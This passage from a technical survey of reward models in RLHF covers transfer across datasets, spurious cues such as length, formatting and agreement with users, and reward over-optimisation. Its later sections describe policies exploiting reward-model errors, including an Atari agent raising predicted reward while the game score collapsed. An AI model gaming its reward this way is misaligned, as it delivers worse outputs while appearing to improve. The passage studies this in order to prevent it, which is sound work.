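$$\begin{aligned}\text{raw gain}&=A_m(S,S)-A_w(S,S)\\ \text{out-of-distribution gain}&=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T)\\ \text{net transfer}&=\text{out-of-distribution gain}-\max(0,\,-\text{raw gain})\end{aligned}$$

Net transfer penalises a student that improves on other datasets but becomes worse than its teacher on the dataset it was trained on. The study also reports an older metric, the share of the gap between the teacher and the reference model that the student closes, but this can be misleading when the gap is small. One Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF closed 1,537% of a gap of only 0.08 points.

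Good accuracy on the training dataset did not predict good accuracy on other datasets. A Qwen student trained on weak labels for Anthropic Harmless scored 73.3% on that dataset, slightly above the 72.7% of the model trained on original labels. On RAIL, the student scored 83.3% and the model trained on original labels scored 87.5%. Testing only on Anthropic Harmless would have missed this gap.

All three metrics compare the student with its teacher, which also loses accuracy under the shift. A student can therefore improve greatly on its teacher and still have low accuracy. The best Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 by the study's own method beat its teacher by 8.2 points on Anthropic Helpful, but it reached only 61.2% because the teacher scored 53.0%, barely above chance.

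Absolute accuracies with original labels show how much of the problem is not caused by weak teachers. Each cell below gives the Llama result, then the Qwen result, in per cent.

| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset in the category |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | UltraFeedback: 71.3 / 69.7; Anthropic Helpful: 67.8 / 65.4 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | UltraFeedback: 64.7 / 63.0; HelpSteer3: 61.0 / 58.4 |
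| UltraFeedback | 77.3 / 77.4 | HelpSteer3: 73.5 / 71.9; Anthropic Helpful: 71.5 / 75.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | RAIL: 70.2 / 69.6; PKU-SafeRLHF: 64.9 / 64.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3 / 88.1 | RAIL: 96.5 / 95.3; Anthropic Harmless: 92.6 / 93.2 |
| RAIL | 91.1 / 92.0 | Anthropic Harmless: 90.2 / 87.5; PKU-SafeRLHF: 81.2 / 81.5 |

Averaged over all the transfers, a model trained on original labels from a different dataset scores 5.2 points lower than one trained on the target dataset. Replacing the original labels with a weak teacher's lowers the score by another 1.2 points under plain weak-to-strong training. Distribution shift therefore lowers the score more than four times as much as weak supervision does here.

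The 5.2-point average combines an average loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness with one of only 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low mainly because models trained on either of the other datasets beat the models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test set. Even the 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher trained on RAIL scored 93.6% there, more than the 8-billion-parameter model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. The study does not explain this. PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may be noisier than its test labels, or the shared training settings may suit it badly. Without the four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, the average loss rises to 7.4 points.

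### Anchoring the student to its pretrained representation

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes that part of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself. The pretrained model already represents much that is useful for judging responses, and training on one dataset may push those representations towards that dataset's peculiarities. Its remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

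$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\,\big[D(x,y_1)+D(x,y_2)\big],\qquad D(x,y)=\frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t\in y}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ is the usual loss with the teacher's probabilities as labels, $h_t$ is the student's final-layer vector at token $t$ of the response, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's vector, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and is not used afterwards.

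ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. This count slightly overstates the evidence because it includes each of ANCHOR's transfer results twice, once as net transfer and once as out-of-distribution gain. The two measures are equal whenever a student does at least as well as its teacher on in-distribution data, as every ANCHOR student did.

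The improvement is small in absolute terms. Plain weak-to-strong students scored 6.4 points below models trained on the test dataset's own labels, and ANCHOR students scored 5.5 points below. ANCHOR reduced the loss from weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. The 5.2-point loss from shift was measured on the reference models trained on original labels, so these comparisons don't show whether anchoring those models would reduce it.

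The gain did carry over to choosing among responses. Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 chose among four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, where chance is 25%. The plain student picked the best response 45.2% of the time and the ANCHOR student 48.9%.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. In its favour, a linear classifier trained on the ANCHOR student's frozen vectors predicted preferences better than one trained on the plain student's, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. However, the strongest anchoring kept the representations closest to the original but gave worse accuracy than weaker anchoring, so preserving them is not enough on its own.

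The clearest failure is Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The ANCHOR student got 56.8%, 2.6 points below its teacher. Drift from the pretrained representation doesn't seem to be the cause, because a stronger anchor lowered accuracy to 54.3% instead of raising it. Anchoring a middle layer gave 55.4%. Weak labels aren't a good explanation either, because the model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4%, also below the teacher. Something about HelpSteer3 itself seems to lower Qwen's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful.

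### Transfer that works

Translating a preference pair changes its wording but usually not the reasons for preferring one response. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a small Gemma reward model on English Reddit answers and tested it on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. It averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 66% for models trained on translated pairs. In a similar test, they trained on formal rewrites of posts and tested on the original, messier posts, which lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

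Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, got a stronger result with newer 3-billion-parameter models. On Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese translations of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in chat, safety and reasoning, reward models trained in English beat models trained in the test language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. One exception was easy chat questions in Chinese, where the English-trained models were 11 to 14 points worse.

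The training data in the other languages was machine-translated, so this does not mean that English pairs are better than native ones. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, similar to the idea behind ANCHOR. Training in English changed the pretrained model's representations least, while training in Korean made its vectors for different languages most alike.

Reward models that transfer successfully to other languages can still be less accurate in some of them. Two public reward models that scored about 90% on the English benchmark scored 79% to 80% in Spanish and 70% to 73% in Chinese. More recent models do better. In *CroCo* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model beat the published baselines on RewardBench translated into 23 languages. The accuracy of general-purpose models prompted to act as judges can vary even less across languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested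 such judges on questions about images, and GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Some cheaper judges scored far lower, but their accuracy was mostly similar across languages. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 40.8% with a variance of only 2.6 across 25 languages, so its low accuracy was due to the task rather than the translation.

Accuracy on pairs is an indirect measure, but people have also judged the final outputs. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained in one language to improve a policy writing in another. Human judges preferred the improved policy's outputs to the original's in up to about 70% of cases. Sometimes the foreign reward model worked better than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a policy writing in Spanish, for example, can't easily exploit a reward model's bias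 toward particular English words.

Reward models can also partly generalize to problems harder than those they were trained on. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge solutions to the easier problems in MATH, a set of competition questions with five difficulty levels, and applied them to levels 4 and 5. The labels recorded whether a solution or a step was correct, so the training was similar to preference learning but not quite the same. Sampling many solutions and weighting each one's vote by its reward beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems. A reward model trained only on introductory programming tasks also helped with harder ones. Using it to pick the best of 16 programs, instead of taking a single sample, raised the share of interview-level tasks solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

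Reinforcement learning against such a reward model improved accuracy much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In the best run, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones.

Later work on *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, has found mixed results on harder problems. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH that beat a comparable public model on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, concludes that existing process reward models perform worse as problems get harder.

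*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) collects scores that help to interpret that decline. A model trained on human labels for MATH solutions scored 68.2 on grade-school problems and 44.3 on the hardest set. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job without that training, scored 79.2 and 53.5. The two declines are nearly equal, so most of the trained model's decline probably reflects harder problems rather than a narrow training set. The reasoning model o1-mini's score fell by only 11 points. How well a reward model judges solutions to hard problems seems to depend a good deal on whether the underlying model could solve them.

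Studies of models that produce answers rather than score them disagree about how well training on easy problems transfers to harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods improved performance on harder versions of the same task. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), models trained on the easiest questions did well on slightly harder ones, but their performance fell quickly as difficulty increased further.

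In the successes with both mathematics and translation, the standard stays the same. For example, a correct proof is correct at any level. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model to rate short fragments of argument, then applied it to whole student essays. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essays. A good essay needs more than good fragments, so the human raters may have been applying a different standard as well as reading longer texts.

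### Failed generalisation or different raters

In any cross-dataset test, a reward model's errors may arise because it applies its learned standard badly to new data or because the new raters used a different standard. More robust training could help with the first problem but not the second.

Random disagreement among raters can't explain the gaps in the table above. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the test labels is flipped at random. A model that agrees with the clean labels at rate $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

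$$\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,a .$$

Noise lowers every good model's score and shrinks the difference between two models by the factor $1-2\epsilon$. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues cite a human agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's data. If raters err independently and equally often, that corresponds to $\epsilon\approx0.25$ and a maximum accuracy of about 75%. The Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful, at 72.6%, would be close to that maximum, and its 12-point gap from the model trained on HelpSteer3 would be about 23 points on clean labels.

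There are signs of systematic disagreement in preference labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several preference datasets against an independent reward model and found that the labels in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer (an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series) often conflicted with its scores. This check is somewhat circular, since the independent model has its own standard. People also disagree within a single dataset. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extracted 20,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 as an example of data with measurable differences among annotators.

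*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests ANCHOR against other methods, including SEAM, in which the pretrained strong model writes rationales based on general principles and the weak model uses them to choose labels. A model trained on HelpSteer3 pairs with these labels has seen the same kind of text as the reference model, but its training labels reflect a different standard.

| Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 pairs with | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
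|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79.2% | 58.4% |
| SEAM labels | 64.2% | 67.6% |

The SEAM labels agree poorly with HelpSteer3's raters but much better with Anthropic's. Qwen trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scores 71.3%, 13 points more than Qwen trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. Replacing those labels with SEAM's closed about 9 of the 13 points, which suggests that most of Qwen's failure came from a difference between the two groups of raters' standards. For Llama, the same change closed only 2 of 12 points, so failed generalisation could explain much of its failure.

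Other results show that reward models make clear mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. LeVine and colleagues kept the original labels when they translated the summaries, and accuracy still fell. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three experienced annotators relabeled 50 RewardBench items that the paper's ten best models most often got wrong. Their majority labels matched the benchmark's 98% of the time, so nearly all of those 50 were real errors. In *RMGAP* (2026), the prompt states which kind of response the user wants, yet a strong recent reward model picks the right response only 70% of the time.

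A simulation can change the standard that raters judge by while keeping everything else the same. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trained models to infer a simulated rater's preferences from a few example choices. The models were accurate for the types of rater they had trained on and much less accurate for a new type. Adding the time each rater took to decide, which indicates how strong the preference was, restored most of the lost accuracy.

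With real data, the direct test is to have one group of raters label pairs from both datasets. Lin and colleagues came close to this when they had GPT-4 label new responses under UltraFeedback's own protocol. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does not include this step, so its comparisons can't separate a change in labelling standard from the other shifts. If a reward model fails on a new dataset, a developer could relabel a few hundred of the dataset's pairs under the old instructions. If the model's predictions match these labels, it has generalised well and needs training labels that follow a different standard; otherwise, it has failed to generalise.

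## Reliance on length, style and other surface features

A reward model can also misjudge new answers because it learned to reward something that merely accompanied good answers in training. Suppose a bank's staff like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. Length then predicts their choices but isn't the reason for them. A reward model that rewards length will look accurate until a chatbot pads an incomplete answer with repetition. Researchers call this *shortcut learning* and the misleading feature a *spurious cue*.

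### How a shortcut forms

Any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, whatever the reason it works. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted surface features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which many leading open reward models train on. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For a reward model that could detect nothing but formatting, the loss on those pairs would be lowest with a bonus for lists of

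$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345}\approx 0.64 .$$

The bonus for bullet points summarizes the labels correctly, but it is a mistake when the model gives it to a bad answer. A model that also detects quality needs a smaller bonus. But where bullet points and quality mostly occur together, the labels do little to determine how to divide the credit between them, as in the earlier example with quality and length. Formatting is also usually easier to detect than, for example, an error in a legal argument.

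### Tests on 69 distribution shifts

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest early study of what reward models learn in place of the intended standard. Clymer, Baker and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test datasets and fine-tuned LLaMA-30B as a reward model on around 650 examples at a time. In most datasets, each instruction had one response that followed it and one that plainly did not.

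Most of the shifts were simply extreme, such as a move to a new skill, a much harder version of a task, or a different language, and the reward model generalized well to these. After training on Python problems, it was 84% accurate on questions about US history, and after training on easy visual puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

The other shifts were probes for specific errors. In one probe, the instruction forbids something, such as answering in capital letters, but mentions that the responder would receive $100 for doing it. The reward models often gave a higher score to the response that did the forbidden thing. The table gives results for models trained on an ordinary task and tested on a probe.

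| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Choosing the more predictable response | Model trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Obeying despite an offered reward | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions that often fool people | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
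| Visual puzzles | Not repeating a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The last column shows that the network could tell the responses apart, so a lack of ability is not the explanation. Training on the ordinary task had not taught it to score responses by whether they followed the instruction. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models favoured a persona that resembles internet text and is helpful, accurate and interested in money.

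*Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is part of the explanation. Across the shifts, the reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.7 with the accuracy of always choosing the response with lower perplexity, a rule that needs no training. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs but with the correct labels on only 66%.

Models may have learned to prefer low-perplexity responses from their training data, as they learn other spurious cues. Wrong answers vary widely and most are hard to predict, so choosing the lower-perplexity response was right on 78% of the training pairs for the extreme shifts. Two results count against this explanation. If models learned the rule in training, those trained on data where it works best should later share more of its mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.2. And when the researchers trained models on data where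 the rule usually fails, the link between the models' accuracy and the rule's accuracy disappeared, whereas a learned cue should have reversed it. The researchers suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, are more prominent in the network's representation. This would fit the earlier point that gradient descent gives more weight to features that vary more in the representation, but their evidence for it is weak.

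On a benchmark of 15 difficult distribution shifts, nine extreme and six probing, larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Methods that use the network's internal vectors helped somewhat. The best of them, Mass Mean Shift, subtracts the average vector for bad responses from the average for good ones and scores new responses along the resulting direction. It beat ordinary fine-tuning overall but was still close to or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

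One of those 15 shifts isolates length. The better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test, and the fine-tuned model scored far below chance. For some other shifts, replacing just six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution changed the result dramatically. On the length shift, the model still preferred short responses even when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones. Preferring the shorter response is correct for the other 90%, so it still lowers the loss a great deal, and the network may have memorised the exceptions instead of learning a different rule.

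### Length, confidence and agreement in newer models

These experiments used a 2023 model and very little data, but later reward models have similar problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa model. To isolate the effect of length, they generated three answers to each of a set of school maths problems, consisting of a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one, with and without the padding.

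The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers and was much more accurate on the padded ones, so it was mostly scoring length. Several of the recent models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Reward models also penalize expressions of doubt too heavily. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher, though a wrong answer is less harmful if it comes with a warning.

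To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, the researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred the answer that matched it in 24% to 63% of cases. A Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B did so least often and DeBERTa most often. A model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but it also preferred the wrong answer 58% of the time when the user suggested that.

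Reward models' scores may even depend on which language model a text sounds like. For each response, the researchers measured how much more predictable it was to one language model than to a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

### Rewording

If a reward model judges meaning, its rankings should change when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording does.

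*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of sensitivity to meaning, which used pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B picked the right answer to a given question 53.6% of the time and the right question for a given answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% and 81.7% for people. Two fixes raised the models' figures to only 57.3% and 54.1%: swapping synonyms into the training responses, and averaging each response's score with the scores of very similar training examples.

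Ordinary preference pairs seldom include a good answer to a different question, so training does little to teach a reward model to check whether an answer fits the question. This would also help explain why random changes to the prompt did so little damage in the summarisation tests described earlier.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changes in wording alone. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark on which leading reward models exceed 95% accuracy, transforming both responses in each pair in ways that preserved the correct ranking. Accuracy fell for large and small models, both scalar and generative, in some cases to well below chance.

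In RewardBench's maths pairs, the preferred solution always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut reward models' accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score depended on the formatting.

Other transformations are less like normal use, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained their own reward model. Its performance fell by 5 to 12 points under paraphrasing alone, depending on the category, and by 9 to 22 points under the other transformations.

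They then added a penalty, $\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$, for scoring a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently. This roughly halved the drop on chat questions and also helped with transformations unlike paraphrasing. On the transformed pairs, it raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered it by 2 points in safety. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points.

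### Preferences that people really have

People may like lists. If so, a reward model that gives lists a higher score is correctly reflecting their preferences, and training it to stop makes it less accurate. A correlation between lists and reward doesn't show that the lists themselves raise the reward, because answers with lists may also be more complete or have fewer typos.

What separates the cases is an experiment that changes one feature, leaves the rest of the answer alone, and shows both versions to people as well as to the reward model. If $Y(1)$ is a response with the feature and $Y(0)$ the same response without it, the feature's causal effect on the reward is

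$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(X,Y(1))-r(X,Y(0))\,].$$

Language models can write the second version, but they also tend to fix typos and tidy the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the feature and the second removes it again. The method then compares the two rewrites, which have both had the same tidying. The side effects cancel on average if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the feature.

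Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method on four reward models trained on the Skywork data. For each of five features, they showed people 100 pairs, collected three judgements per pair, and counted how often the reward models disagreed with the majority.

Reward models and people largely agreed about lists. The models preferred the version structured as a list 89.5% of the time, people preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon, and on more than half of those testing vague answers that touch on many points. When only one response in the training data contained jargon, annotators had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, so the models had learned a strong preference from a weak correlation.

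Reward models and people can favor a feature equally often overall and still disagree on individual pairs. Both chose the version that agreed with the user roughly half the time, but they made different choices on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would differ on 50%.

The researchers then trained the reward models against each feature, using new pairs in which the rejected response exaggerated that feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, because the models had not preferred these features too strongly before this training.

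This experiment uses the raters' choices as the standard, but a confident tone can mislead raters too. Its test of length also used padding, so it doesn't show how much people value length that adds content.

### DynaCF: giving less weight to sensitive pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of training pairs that the model currently ranks by surface features. The method has four steps:

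1. Before training, fixed rules produce edited versions of each preferred response. They remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, and tone down confident or flattering phrases. The rules for maths and code are stricter and must preserve every number. Edits that change too much of the text are thrown away.
2. During training, the current model computes the pair's reward margin $m$, and the margin $m_k$ after the $k$-th edited version replaces the preferred response.
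3. The pair's sensitivity is the average change in margin plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking:

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|\;+\;\mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[m_k<0].$$

4. The pair's usual loss is multiplied by a weight, $w=\max(0.1,\,1-s)$.

If removing the bullet points lowers a pair's margin from 1.5 to 1.3, and this is the only edit, then $s=0.2$ and the pair keeps 80% of its weight. If another pair's margin falls from 0.6 to −0.3, the change alone is 0.9, and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. Pairs without a valid edit keep their full weight, as do all pairs during the first 5% of training.

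The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3, starting from Qwen3 models of two sizes, and compared DynaCF with the ordinary loss. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
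| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest where style is misleading, as expected if the method works for the stated reason. On the hard pairs, however, DynaCF only raised the smaller model's accuracy from below chance to about chance (50%). The larger model gained much less outside RM-Bench, and without error bars, its 0.1-point gain on RewardBench 2 is weak evidence of improvement.

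Updating the sensitivities throughout training raised the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score to 73.1, from 69.0 with the ordinary loss. Computing them only once lowered it, to 66.4 when done before training and 67.7 when done after the initial phase. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities identify the wrong pairs. Training directly on the edited responses as extra preference pairs also lowered the results slightly. The procedure adds about 12% to the computation required.

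However, DynaCF cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real preference. If people like lists, a pair whose margin depends on a list is sound evidence, but DynaCF still gives it less weight. The sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles $|m-m_k|$ without changing any ranking.

### Removing length from the reward

A more direct remedy is to take length out of the score. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including length-balanced training pairs, explicit length penalties, and ODIN, which learns separate quality and length components and discards the length component.

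Fein and colleagues correct reward models for length bias after training. They find the direction that separates padded from concise answers in the model's final vectors and subtract each vector's component along it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, but accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when the corrected models picked the best of 64 maths solutions. The technique failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed something useful, such as agreement with right ones.

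Like DynaCF, these methods only handle features that someone has named in advance. Removing length from the score can also discard useful information, since length partly reflects thoroughness. A length penalty also discourages a policy from admitting doubt, because hedging takes words. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy with a length penalty on the reward. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence.

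It is hard to check whether a correction has removed length bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that cut the average correlation between length and reward across a whole dataset from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, all four recent reward models they tested favoured shorter answers among those to the same prompt. Correlations across prompts also depend on the free constant $c(x)$, so they can vanish while the bias among answers to the same prompt, which affects best-of-$n$ selection, remains. Of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported enough about the resulting policies to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

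## How training against a reward model creates distribution shift

A reward model that has learned to favor long or confident answers does limited harm while it only grades existing text. The harm grows when developers train a policy on its scores, because training makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, a change called policy-induced shift.

At the start of training, the policy's answers resemble those in the preference pairs, so a higher score usually means a better answer. Training gradually moves the policy towards answers that were rare in those pairs, and the reward model makes larger errors on them because it learned from few similar comparisons. Answers that score too high become more common, while those that score too low soon stop appearing. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes the overestimates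 to exploration, because reinforcement learning samples new answers to find better ones, and some of these fall outside the reward model's data.

### Selection turns random errors into upward errors

Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. For an answer drawn at random, the error averages zero. But if we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average 2.5 above the mean, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

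Policy-induced shift is worse than a random shift of the same size because selection favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. A random shift can make the errors just as large, but they fall in both directions and partly cancel. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

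Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above every sound answer. On random pairs, this error lowers preference accuracy by at most about 2 points. But best-of-16 returns a flawed answer 15% of the time, and best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time.

Independent noise of ordinary size can't make quality fall, however. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for normally distributed quality $X$ and noise $Z$, which with both means at zero is

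$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Quality keeps rising with the score $s$, but more slowly than $s$ does. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the highest scores than elsewhere.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a simple case. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-$n$ first improves and then deteriorates. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

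$$n^{*}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong answers, $n^{*}$ is about 23. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, $n^{*}$ is about 270,000. Two reward models that look alike on ordinary answers can therefore tolerate very different amounts of selection.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

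The Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reprinted comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The reward model was a network that predicted a reward from the game screen and learned from comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program labeled the comparisons using the game's true score, so the researchers could collect thousands of labels without human error. The full schedule used 6,800 labels for each of nine games.

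Normally the agent and the reward model trained together, and the researchers kept labeling the agent's latest play. For this test, they took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The frozen model retained everything it had learned in a successful run, so the new agent should have had an easier task.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose throughout training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. This is probably because the old labels corrected the first agent's mistakes and the new agent made different ones.

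Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation of the reward model when labelling continued during training, although the score sometimes dropped temporarily, especially with noisy labels. This early result is the main argument for retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's scaling laws

The true score in an Atari game can be read directly from the game, but a chatbot's true quality is a matter of human judgement, and tracking it during training would take a great many labels. To avoid collecting them, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of the labels for testing and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million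 to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score of its answers.

They measured the amount of optimisation as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-$n$ this needs no measurement, because

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

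With the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is conventionally written with the same symbol.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted best, but it can't be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

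Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$.

| Distance $d$ | KL (nats) | Samples $n$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
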